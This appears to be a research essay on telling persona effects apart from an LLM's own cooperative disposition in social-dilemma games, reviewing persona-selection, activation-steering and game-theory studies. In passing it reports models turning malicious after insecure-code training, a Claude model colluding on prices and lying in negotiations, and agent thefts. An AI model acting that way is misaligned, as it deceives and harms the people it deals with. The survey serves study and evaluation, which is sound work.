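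The simplest way to test this view is to ask model m, as an outside observer, how often people of type p cooperate. Let G(m, p) be the rate it predicts. If the agent acts on the model's picture of a human, its cooperation rate under persona p, C(m, p), should be close to G(m, p), even if that prediction is wrong about real people. If the agent acts on the model's own tendency whatever the persona, C(m, p) should stay near the default rate, C(m, 0).

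Suppose that real shepherds cooperate 40% of the time, a model predicts that they cooperate 70% of the time, and the model itself cooperates 90% of the time by default. If it cooperates 70% of the time when playing a shepherd, it appears to be acting on its picture of shepherds. If it still cooperates 90% of the time, it appears to be ignoring the persona. Comparing the model only with real shepherds would miss this difference, because both results would count as failures. Either result could be a coincidence with a single persona, so the experimenter would need to test several, including some for which the model predicts more cooperation than its default.

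Ma did something close to this by running the dictator games again and asking the models to predict what each person would give. The largest Llama model again matched human studies on ten details, and GPT-4o matched them on four, compared with two when it played the person. One would expect such similar results if a model used the same picture to play a person and to predict one. But Ma compared how many details matched human studies, not whether a model gave the same amount when playing a person as it predicted that person would give. A model's default generosity could also influence both answers, just as generous people may assume that others are generous.

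An experimenter could deal with this problem by changing the model's picture of shepherds, for example by adding to a dictator game prompt a report that shepherds in the region usually keep everything for themselves. If the report changes the model's prediction of what a shepherd would give but not what the model gives when playing one, its giving doesn't depend on its picture of shepherds. If both change, the model may be acting on the new picture, or it may have taken the report as a hint about how to behave. Showing the same report to an agent with no persona would help tell these apart, since a hint should affect that agent too. The dictator game suits this test because the recipient has no choice to make. In a shared pasture, the report would also change what the agent expects its neighbors to do, which is a good reason to graze more even for an agent with no persona.

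None of these studies compares all three rates. Ma reports the rates for behavior in the role and for the prediction, but not for the default, while Cera Palatsi and colleagues report only the default rate. Ferraz and colleagues also ran agents without a personality, instructed not to play a role, but they don't report how often those agents made or accepted each offer.

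## The view that the default assistant is also a persona

On a third view, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no persona prompt is also a character. It is polite, calls itself an AI and declines some requests. On this view, the developer installed it through post-training, much as an experimenter installs John with a few sentences. The default rate, C(m, 0), would then be the score of one more persona, whereas the comparisons proposed so far treat it as the model's own tendency.

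### How training selects the assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post for Anthropic, which develops Claude, sets out this view. It claims no originality and cites Andreas and Shanahan's group, among others. Like Andreas, Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns from its training text to write as many kinds of speakers, and they count fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction among them. Before post-training, a developer can get a crude assistant from such a model by formatting the text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's next line. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training keeps this arrangement and changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is.

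In the forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, they describe this in terms of probability. Before post-training, the model in effect holds many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then counts as evidence. One way to write this is to give hypothesis h a weight w(h), which training on answer y to question x changes to

w′(h) ∝ w(h) · P(y | x, h),

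where P(y | x, h) is the probability that a character of type h would give that answer. Suppose a kind helper and a sarcastic one start with equal weight, and the kind helper would give the answer in the example 90% of the time, the sarcastic one 30%. The kind helper's weight rises from 50% to 75% after one such example and to 90% after two. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training does nothing except this kind of updating, but they consider it a useful approximation.

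A few sentences in the prompt select John, and a long course of training selected the assistant, but in both cases the model is writing lines for a character. The prompt also supplies further evidence about that character during a run. Even without John, a prompt that mentions a lake, a mayor and a restaurant hints at what sort of person should be answering, so the default character can differ between the lake and pasture scenarios.

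Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began expressing a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentions this. A programmer who slips in security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. If the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, even though the code is the same. This fits the idea that the model is learning what sort of character would write such an answer.

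Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has no aims and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the model has alien aims that the character hides. In one of their experiments, a text in the user's voice told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The text stopped before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The version without post-training usually gave the two about equal odds in tests of this kind. The post-trained model thus favored the outcome the assistant would prefer even when it was writing as the user. Perhaps the preference belongs to the underlying model, or perhaps post-training spread the character's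 preferences more widely than the developer intended. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

### A direction inside the model

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can average and compare. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used them to locate the assistant in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prepared five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. They discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations for the rest. Then they asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference

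mean activations of the default answers − mean activations of the fully played roles.

This definition guarantees that the default lies toward one end of the axis on average, so a result from the roles alone is more telling. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default answers. They found a very similar direction in all three models, with bards and ghosts toward one end and evaluators and consultants toward the other. The default answers fell almost at the professional end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions.

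Any set of activations has a position in such a space, so the position alone doesn't prove that the assistant is a character. Steering, or adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model writes, gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues steered the models while prompting them to play 50 occupational roles. Without steering, the models typically kept their AI identity. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that developed it, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical voice. Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

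If "fisherman" works like "economist", a GovSim agent may be the assistant doing a fisherman's job, and C(m, fisherman) and C(m, 0) may largely describe the same character. This is uncertain because Lu and colleagues deliberately chose occupations close to the assistant and asked about identity, not about how much fish to catch.

Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the versions without post-training. Completions of "My job is to" shifted toward supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and religious purposes became rarer. They conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters and acquires other features, such as being an AI, during post-training.

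The default can also shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about AI self-awareness. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona.

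A simulated society with threats, pleas and deaths may resemble the emotional conversations more than the coding ones. An agent that starts a run as the assistant might then have drifted far from it by the twelfth month. However, none of the experiments involved a social dilemma, and distance from the assistant doesn't reliably predict how a character will behave. Prompts for an angel and a demon moved Qwen about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The models were also mid-sized and ran without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models may drift less from the assistant.

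### A part the model plays almost all the time

If the assistant is a character, its cooperation may seem to be only an act. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a similar worry about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. A model that writes as if distressed may be pretending for one conversation because the prompt suggested it. It may be acting out the feelings of the assistant, a character it plays almost all the time. Or it may have a state that does in the model what distress does in people, whether or not the model is conscious of it. Williams argues that current evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

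Restraint with a shared resource raises the same question, but many safety concerns don't depend on the answer. As with the thefts in Emergence World, the harm is the same whether or not the agent is playing a part. Williams accepts that a model that robustly plays a character with a mental state may pose similar safety concerns to one that really has the state.

The distinction still matters for predicting when the restraint will fail because, as Williams points out, the possibilities imply different triggers and remedies. If the restraint comes from the prompt, rewriting the prompt could remove it. If it belongs to the assistant, the danger is anything that moves the model away from the assistant, including the emotional conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw drift. A company would then have to monitor long runs as well as control who writes prompts.

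In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) question whether such a steady part is pretense. They define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can recognize across contexts, and argue that if language models have minds, the persona is a serious candidate for being one. Williams leans toward role play, partly because a few directions in the activations seem to control a model's persona, which looks more like an actor keeping a part in mind than like human personality. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a shared resource the agents will take doesn't need to settle this dispute.

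### Four meanings of "the model's own disposition"

If the default assistant is also a persona, an evaluator has to decide what "the model's own disposition" means. It could mean the default behavior, C(m, 0), or what stays constant across many personas. A simple measure of the latter is the lowest rate in the set, min C(m, p). It could also mean the average of C(m, p) over a stated set of personas, or C(m, d), the rate under the deployment prompt d.

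Suppose a company wants an agent to manage one farm's share of a reservoir. The deployment prompt calls the agent Iris, makes it the farm's water manager and tells it to secure enough water for the crops. The table gives invented cooperation rates for two models.

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 90% | 65% |
| Fisherman | 80% | 60% |
| Mediator | 100% | 65% |
| Schoolteacher | 80% | 60% |
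| Trader | 20% | 55% |
| Iris, the water manager | 45% | 62% |

Model X is more cooperative than Model Y by default and on average over the four characters from fisherman to trader (70% against 60%). Model Y is more cooperative as Iris and has the higher minimum over the four characters (55% against 20%). An evaluator could defend 90%, 70%, 45% or 20% as the answer to how cooperative X is, depending on what the question means. The choice of meaning matters for models like X, whose behavior depends heavily on the persona, but hardly matters for Y, whose four answers all lie between 55% and 65%.

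The average also depends on which personas are in the set. If the evaluator replaces the schoolteacher with a landlord who cooperates as often as the trader, X's average falls to 55% and Y's to about 59%, which reverses the ranking.

Researchers might hope to find the constant part inside the model instead of in its behavior. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model prefers a task. For the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. For an evil persona, it was high for phishing. The same direction worked for both characters while the preference reversed, so a mechanism that stays constant needn't produce a constant disposition. (The direction's causal role is less certain. Williams reports that steering along it changed the choices of one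 model but not those of a larger one.)

### Whether the default deserves priority

Someone can accept that the assistant is a character and still object to treating it as equivalent to John. Developers train the assistant deliberately, most users meet it, and it returns without anyone asking for it. Beckmann and Butlin call it a "privileged persona" for such reasons. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and at first it consistently complied with unethical requests. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials. Training may also change a model more deeply than a prompt does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that intensive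 character training shifted a model's internal representation of truth more than prompts did.

The usual reply is that deployed agents seldom run as the bare assistant, because they too receive names, roles and goals. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model in charge of a vending business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The collusion was itself a form of cooperation among the sellers at the buyers' expense, so an evaluator also has to specify whose joint benefit counts. An agent that scores well in a conversation without a role may still harm buyers when it is given one.

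How much the reply weakens the objection depends on how far the deployment prompt moves the model. Lu and colleagues' lawyer and economist personas mostly remained AI assistants with a specialty, and for prompts like those the default rate could be a fair estimate. A profit target may change behavior a great deal even if the agent still calls itself an AI. If the prompt isn't yet known, as when a developer releases a model for general use, the default is the most reasonable starting point. Once the prompt exists, the evaluator can test the model with it and has little reason to rely on the default.

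### What each meaning requires an evaluator to measure

To report default behavior, an evaluator has to run the model in the dilemma without giving it a name, occupation or traits, and with as little of the human story as the rules allow. The evaluator also has to define "no persona". Lu and colleagues pooled answers given with no system prompt and answers given under prompts such as "You are a large language model", but these conditions could produce different cooperation rates in a dilemma, so the evaluator should report them separately. Drift can't be measured from a single decision, so a claim about long runs needs the cooperation rate at the beginning and at the end.

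To support a claim about what stays constant across personas, an evaluator should look for exceptions. Adding a persona can lower the true minimum cooperation rate but never raise it, so the evaluator should include characters likely to break cooperation and report how many they tried. Chance also lowers the observed minimum. If a model truly cooperates in 80% of runs under each of fifty personas, and each persona gets five independent runs, the probability that at least one persona scores 40% or lower is about 95%. The evaluator can correct for this by retesting the lowest-scoring personas in fresh runs.

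An evaluator who reports an average across personas has to publish the list of personas and their weights, preferably before seeing any results, and use the same list for every model. Otherwise, swapping a schoolteacher for a landlord could change which model scores highest.

To measure how an agent will behave in deployment, the evaluator must test it with the actual prompt, including the goal and the tools, and with neighbors like those it will have. The evaluator must repeat the test when the company rewrites the prompt or changes the model. If several prompts are in use, averaging the results by each prompt's share, as with the hard-nosed traders, leaves out how the agents affect one another. For example, if Iris managed water for nine farms out of ten and a harder bargainer managed it for the tenth, the evaluator would need to test them drawing from the same reservoir.

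## How much persona instructions change cooperation in games

How much a persona distorts the reading of an agent's cooperation depends partly on the size of the persona effect, C(m, p) − C(m, 0). This is the error an evaluator makes by reporting a model's cooperation rate under a persona as its default rate. If playing John the fisherman changes the rate by two or three points, the evaluator can ignore the confound and treat the rate under the persona as a fair estimate of the default. If a persona changes the rate by fifty points, the rate under that persona is little evidence of how the model behaves without one.

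The effect of persona instructions on cooperation is easiest to measure in short games, because an experimenter can change only one sentence of the prompt and repeat the game hundreds of times. The usual choice is the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

### Early results with GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could make choices that matched a described character. They wrote cooperative, competitive, altruistic and self-interested personas and had the model play each one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against various partners and in a single dictator game. Its choices matched the personas to some extent, more clearly in the dictator game. The cooperative personas showed some sign of reciprocating cooperation in the repeated game, and a later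 version of the model showed some altruism.

The difference between the games makes sense because a selfish dictator's obvious move is to keep the money, while a selfish player who will meet the same partner again may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. A persona can therefore seem to have little effect in a repeated game even if the model follows it faithfully.

A model may also fail to follow a persona because it isn't capable enough. Phelps and Russell note that Horton's fairness-minded and selfish characters behaved as expected only in the newer versions of GPT-3, while the older versions made the same choices whatever the prompt said. The lack of a persona effect in those older versions is therefore not evidence of a firm character. Phelps and Russell also describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari (2024) that varied the relationship between the two players. In the prisoner's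 dilemma, GPT-4, the more capable model, cooperated at the maximum rate when the players were friends looking for a compromise, and at the minimum rate when they were chief executives, industry leaders or colleagues competing for a promotion.

### A model told its own personality

A persona that accurately describes the model itself should have no effect. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times each. It scores the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from 1 to 5. All three models scored higher on agreeableness than the average person, at about 4.25 compared with 3.66.

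The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in 100 trials, against five simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. The control prompt contained only the rules and the aim of the game. The other prompt also listed the model's own five scores as "your personality traits".

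Given the scores, all three models cooperated at least as much as in the control condition. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the program that always defects and with the random one, and earned less as a result. GPT-3.5-turbo's cooperation with the three friendlier programs hardly changed, but it was already high without the scores and had little room to rise. An evaluator who had tested it only against those three would have concluded that the persona had no effect.

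GPT-5 reacted differently. Without the scores, it often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond. Against a player who always cooperates, this earns 32 points (3 in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last) instead of 30. With the scores in the prompt, GPT-5 cooperated close to 100% of the time with the three friendlier programs, so it mostly gave up the two extra points. If only the last round changed, the persona raised its cooperation rate by at most ten percentage points. GPT-5 cooperated about as often as before with the program that always defects, so the scores did not make it as easy to exploit as the older models.

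Sakai and colleagues describe the questionnaire scores as the models' basic personality. If the scores described how the models act, including them in the prompt should not have changed the models' behavior. Perhaps the models describe themselves as more agreeable than they act when points are at stake, as people sometimes do, or perhaps a model treats any statement about its personality as a request to display it. In a further experiment, which set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at their measured values, agreeableness had by far the strongest influence on cooperation in all three models. The models were therefore responding to the scores themselves and not just to the mention of personality.

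For an evaluator, this means that even a persona meant to be neutral, or true, can change the result. It also fits the view that the default assistant is a character, since a prompt can apparently make that character more like its own self-description. (GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the result may not hold for the same model when it thinks at length.)

### Selfish agents that cooperated more

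In these experiments, agents with kinder personas played more cooperatively. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found the reverse in several models. They gave each agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and didn't tell it which one its opponent had received.

Two copies of the same model played suspects in a criminal interrogation, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose between Option A and Option B, and the prompt listed the penalties, which each agent was supposed to keep low. The table shows an agent's own penalty in each case.

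| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 10 | 2 |

Option A gives the lower penalty whatever the other agent does, so A is defection. If both choose B, each gets a penalty of 2 instead of the 6 each would get if both chose A, so B is cooperation.

Han and colleagues mainly studied the effect of stakes, multiplying all the penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory this should change nothing, because the penalties stay in the same proportion to each other. They also ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each model played 200 games at each level of stakes, with equal numbers of cooperative and selfish agents.

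The next table covers five models from the main study and one from the supplement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Han and colleagues kept separate because Google had labeled it a preview. The two middle columns give cooperation rates at the original stakes, calculated from the published averages and differences. The last two columns give the cooperative persona's rate minus the selfish persona's, in percentage points, at the original stakes and at a tenth of them.

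| Model | "Cooperative" | "Selfish" | Difference | Difference at a tenth of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 29% | +69 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 89% | 65% | +24 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 36% | +18 | −23 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55% | 60% | −5 | −10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 65% | 97% | −32 | −43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 77% | −70 | −92 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, at all ten levels of stakes. Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.5 followed the instruction at most levels but did the opposite at the two lowest, where no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1. Only Gemini 3.1 followed it at every level. At a tenth of the original stakes, Gemini 3.1 and its successor, Gemini 3.5, differed by 118 points in their response to the same two sentences.

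The reversal of rankings that the hard-nosed traders illustrated with invented numbers happens here with real ones. Among cooperative agents, Gemini 3.1 ranks first and Qwen last. Among selfish agents, Grok and Qwen take the top two places and Gemini 3.1 comes last. An evaluator who had tested all six models with only one of the personas could have named the most cooperative model with confidence, and the other persona would have given a different answer. (GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku come fourth and fifth either way.)

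The study has no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether Qwen's cooperative persona lowered its cooperation, its selfish persona raised it, or both. It still puts a lower limit on the size of the confound. For any two personas p and r,

|C(m, p) − C(m, 0)| + |C(m, r) − C(m, 0)| ≥ |C(m, p) − C(m, r)|,

so at least one of the two persona effects must be half as large as the gap between the personas, or larger. For Qwen at the original stakes, the gap is 70 points. Whatever Qwen's default rate is, one of these three-word sentences moved it by at least 35 points. The argument doesn't work in the other direction. GPT-5.4 Nano's small gap could mean that neither persona had an effect or that both moved it the same way.

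Average cooperation rates can hide the effects of persona instructions. Claude Haiku's overall rate was 38% at a tenth of the original stakes and 37% at a quarter of them. But at a tenth, agents with the cooperative persona cooperated less often than those with the selfish one (26% versus 50%), while at a quarter they cooperated more often (47% versus 27%).

### Testing the explanation

Han and colleagues think the most likely reason for Qwen's and Grok's behavior is that the story is ambiguous. A suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. A model that takes "You are cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police would confess, which is Option A and counts as defection. They don't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

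It accounts well for Qwen's cooperative agents, which chose B only 7% of the time, but less well for the selfish ones. A selfish suspect should also choose A, which brings a lower penalty in every case, yet Qwen's selfish agents mostly chose B. Perhaps the model treats "selfish" as the opposite of "cooperative", and so as a refusal to help the police. Or a selfish agent might reason that ten rounds of mutual silence bring a total penalty of only 20, against 60 for mutual betrayal, although it's odd that the cooperative agents would miss this.

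The effect of the stakes is a bigger problem for this explanation. Only the numbers changed between levels, while the story, the police and the persona stayed the same. If Claude Haiku understood "cooperative" as loyalty to its partner at a quarter of the original stakes, nothing in the story explains why it would understand the word differently at a tenth, so something about small numbers must also matter.

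Another possibility is that some models read the penalties as rewards. An agent trying to maximize the numbers in the penalty table would do better with option B whatever the other agent chose (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but two agents who both chose A would get 6 each instead of 2. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but now A is cooperation and B is defection. A model that misread the table this way and followed its persona perfectly would choose A when cooperative and B when selfish, and the researchers' scoring would record a complete reversal. That matches both halves of Qwen's behavior. The misreading would also explain why Claude Haiku's personas swapped rates so neatly, if small decimals such as 0.2 and 0.6 look more like scores than prison terms.

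The prompts themselves give some reason to think the models misread penalties as rewards. The Arabic and Chinese versions, which Han and colleagues kept as earlier researchers had written them, list penalties but state the goal as maximizing a reward. That mistake can't be the whole cause, though. At a tenth of the original stakes, Qwen's average difference across the five languages was −92 points. No language can go below −100, so every language must have shown a reversal of −61 or lower, including English, French and Vietnamese. Gemini 3.5's average was −58, and Arabic and Chinese could contribute at most −40 of that. If misread penalties are the explanation, these models misread them even when the prompt correctly asked for low numbers.

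Han and colleagues verified that their software scored the options correctly, but note that this doesn't test whether the models understood the game. Other researchers could use the published transcripts to compare the personas in each language. A stronger reversal in Arabic and Chinese would support the misreading explanation. New runs could separate the two explanations more directly. If the models take "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, replacing "You are cooperative" with "You are cooperative toward the other player" should remove the reversal. If they mistake high penalties for good outcomes, restating the penalties as rewards, so that a higher number is better, should remove it.

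(One check on the numbers already exists, but it doesn't settle this. Writing the penalties for Gemini 3.5 with three decimal places instead of two changed its overall cooperation by about one point. As Claude Haiku shows, the overall rate can stay still while the personas trade places.)

Either explanation would make the reversal less strange. Qwen's selfish and cooperative agents would both be playing their assigned characters faithfully, but in a game they had understood differently from the experimenters. A cooperation rate under a persona would then depend on the model's tendencies, its picture of the character and its reading of the rules, and researchers can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

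### Roles against payoffs in climate games

Personas in simulated societies usually describe a position in the world rather than a single trait. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested such personas when a character's outlook and payoffs favor different choices. Their games have four players: an industrialist who pollutes or produces cleanly, a government that regulates or doesn't, an activist who campaigns or waits, and a group of citizens who buy green products or cheap ones. All four choose at once, and each game lasts one round.

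They wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the outcome in which everyone takes the green action is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In one, a carbon tax makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. In the other 12 scenarios, the equilibrium is the outcome in which everyone takes the opposite action. In one of these, a trade embargo leaves factories unable to run cleanly.

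Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents had personas and whether the prompt listed everyone's payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices or left the agents to infer them from the story. Each persona was two sentences about a character's interests. The activist, for instance, coordinates "civil society pressure for ambitious climate action" and worries about losing momentum. Four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, played every scenario five times under each of the four conditions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the four agents together reached an equilibrium.

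| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green action pays (205 runs each)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89 | 75 | 96 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 98 | 96 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 90 | 98 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| **Pollution pays (60 runs each)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
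| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When polluting was profitable, agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they were shown the payoffs. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% and 90% of runs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override the incentives, and that whoever writes the prompt decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the agents follow their roles or their payoffs.

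The condition without personas removed less than its name suggests, and it also added something. The agents kept their role labels, so an agent without a persona was still the Industrialist or the Activist. In place of the persona, the prompt told them that they were players in a strategic game and should choose the best response to the others' expected actions, with "Nash equilibrium" in brackets. That is an instruction to do what the experiment then measured. (The published version of this prompt also describes the two available actions in identical words. If those words replaced the usual descriptions of clean production and lax pollution controls, the comparison changed a third thing as well.)

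The pattern in the table is consistent with the instruction, rather than the missing persona, making the difference. An agent can only work out a best response if it knows the payoffs, so the instruction should have little effect when they are hidden. Where polluting was the more profitable choice, removing the persona indeed had no effect on either Qwen model while the payoffs were hidden. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to give the same instruction to agents with personas. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote such a prompt, which told each character to maximize its payoff and use the persona only for style. But they report the results for this and their other rewordings as a count of distinct outcomes, which averaged a little over two per scenario. The count shows that wording matters, though some of the variety may be chance, but it doesn't show whether this wording restored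 equilibrium play.

### Four agents and one score

A group can also score 0% when most of its agents respond to incentives, because a run counts only if all four play their part in the equilibrium. If the activist always campaigned, for example, the score would be 0% even if the industrialist, the government and the citizens followed their payoffs in every run.

The outcome counts suggest that something like this happened. In the scenarios where polluting was profitable, with personas and hidden payoffs, all four of Mistral's agents took the green action in 58% of runs and all four of Llama's in 45%. Once the payoffs were shown, both figures fell to zero, as did those for the Qwen models, but no group reached the equilibrium. If the counts are right, all 240 of these runs ended with some agents taking the green action and others not. Showing the payoffs therefore changed some agents' choices,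 even in Llama, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe as nearly unaffected by how they present the game.

The same counts give a better estimate of the personas' influence, because with the payoffs hidden, agents told to find a best response had little information for finding one. Removing the personas lowered the share of fully green runs from 58% to 22% for Mistral, from 45% to 27% for Llama, from 32% to 15% for the larger Qwen model and from 28% to 18% for the smaller one. A group score magnifies such differences. If Mistral's four agents chose independently and were equally likely to take the green action, the fall from 58% to 22% would mean a drop from about 87% to 68% for each agent. A modest persona effect on each fisherman in GovSim could similarly determine whether the lake survives.

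It's also doubtful that the larger Qwen model followed the payoffs once the personas were removed. A model that reliably did so would tend to reach equilibrium in both kinds of scenario, but Qwen's rates were 90% where polluting had the higher payoff and 17% where it didn't. Those rates are closer to the 100% and 0% expected of a model that always pollutes. Over all 53 scenarios, with the payoffs shown, Qwen reached an equilibrium in 58% of runs with personas and 33% without them. Perhaps the prompt's references to strategic games and best responses suggested a ruthless player, in which case the supposedly neutral prompt also acted as a persona.

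(Manoranjan and Gaikwad also state that 89% of this model's equilibria in the last condition were the all-polluting outcome. By their own counts, the figure can't be above 61%, because only 54 of the 88 equilibria occurred in scenarios where that outcome is an equilibrium. The rest must have been something else.)

Not all of these games are social dilemmas. Manoranjan and Gaikwad print the industrialist's payoffs for only one scenario, a debt crisis, in which the industrialist gets 15 when everyone takes the polluting side and 3 when everyone takes the green side. An industrialist who goes green there is making a large sacrifice for the others, rather than contributing to a benefit it shares. When an activist is told that its job is to campaign but its payoffs make campaigning a loss, it has two conflicting descriptions of what it wants, one in words and one in numbers. The models may have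 followed the personas because sentences are easier for them to use than a table of 16 rows with four payoffs each.

### How large the confound is

Personas that describe an attitude can change cooperation a lot or hardly at all. One of the two short persona sentences given to Qwen3 moved its cooperation rate at least 35 points from its default, while GPT-5.4 Nano's rate barely changed at most stakes. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the confound from an attitude persona is small, or correct for it by assuming that a kind persona raises cooperation and a harsh one lowers it.

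These experiments provide less evidence about John the fisherman, however, because he has no stated attitude, and being called a fisherman is a much weaker hint than being called selfish. In Ma's dictator games, age, income and occupation had no detectable effect on GPT-4o's giving, so an occupation alone may have little effect on some models. In the climate games, agents given role labels without descriptions coordinated almost perfectly on the green action where it paid, but the stories and action names also favored that action, and every run included the labels. The prompt that came closest to isolating a label, "You are the [role] agent in this game", was one of the rewordings whose results were pooled.

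The choice of models also limits the conclusions. The climate games used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters. Most of the models in the interrogation game are their makers' smallest and cheapest. Grok ran without reasoning, and GPT-5 used almost none in the personality experiment. More capable models could respond to personas differently. If the reversals come from misread penalties, they should disappear in a model that reasons through the table, and "selfish" would lower cooperation as expected. But a model that understands a character better may also play it more fully. Horton's oldest models ignored their personas, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 exaggerated theirs more than the open models did in the ultimatum game. This suggests that the confound could grow as models improve.

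## What remains when a character's persona is removed

The games in the last section, averaged over many runs, can show that a persona changed a model's cooperation rate. They can't show whether a model playing a fisherman who spares the lake would have made the same choice without the persona. A more direct test is to return to that choice, remove the persona from the prompt and have the model choose again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANIMASK* for 3,846 decisions in stories that six models acted out. The stories aren't social dilemmas, so the results are only indirect evidence about cooperation.

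### Freezing a story and replaying it

Zhang and colleagues chose 20 English short stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts so that no model would have been trained on the endings. For each one, a language model picked a freeze point between 50% and 70% of the way through. From the text before that point, it wrote a card for every main character, covering traits, values, relationships, private knowledge and rules of the form "when this happens, she does that". The persona consisted of this card, a long-term motive and a current goal.

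Each of the six models then replayed all 40 stories from the freeze point, playing every main character. A separate model decided who acted next and what followed from each action, but nothing steered the plot. A replay ended when the central conflict or all the characters' goals were settled, when two rounds passed without real change, or when it ran out of rounds.

To check that the personas hadn't faded, the software interviewed each character five times. It asked nine questions, such as what the character would do if he could escape a danger alone, in two wordings each, and kept the answers out of the story. A language model graded the answers against the card. Characters passed if they scored at least 80 out of 100 on both traits and relationships in four of the five interviews and didn't know another character's secrets. The main results use only the 2,824 decisions, out of 3,846, made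 by characters who passed.

At each decision, the software rebuilt the prompt and replaced the character's card with one sentence, "You are a character in this story." This removed the traits, relationships and motives but kept the name, the location, the factual memories and the history of the replay. The same model then chose again, and Zhang and colleagues call the result the model's default.

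### The persona's call and the model's willingness

They describe a character's choice with a formula. For model M with persona c and history h, the probability of action a is

P(a) ∝ q_c(a | h) · w_M(a | h),

where q is how strongly the persona calls for the action and w is the model's willingness to take it whatever the persona. Here is an invented case with three possible actions.

| Action | Persona's call | Model's willingness | Product | Probability |
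|---|---|---|---|---|
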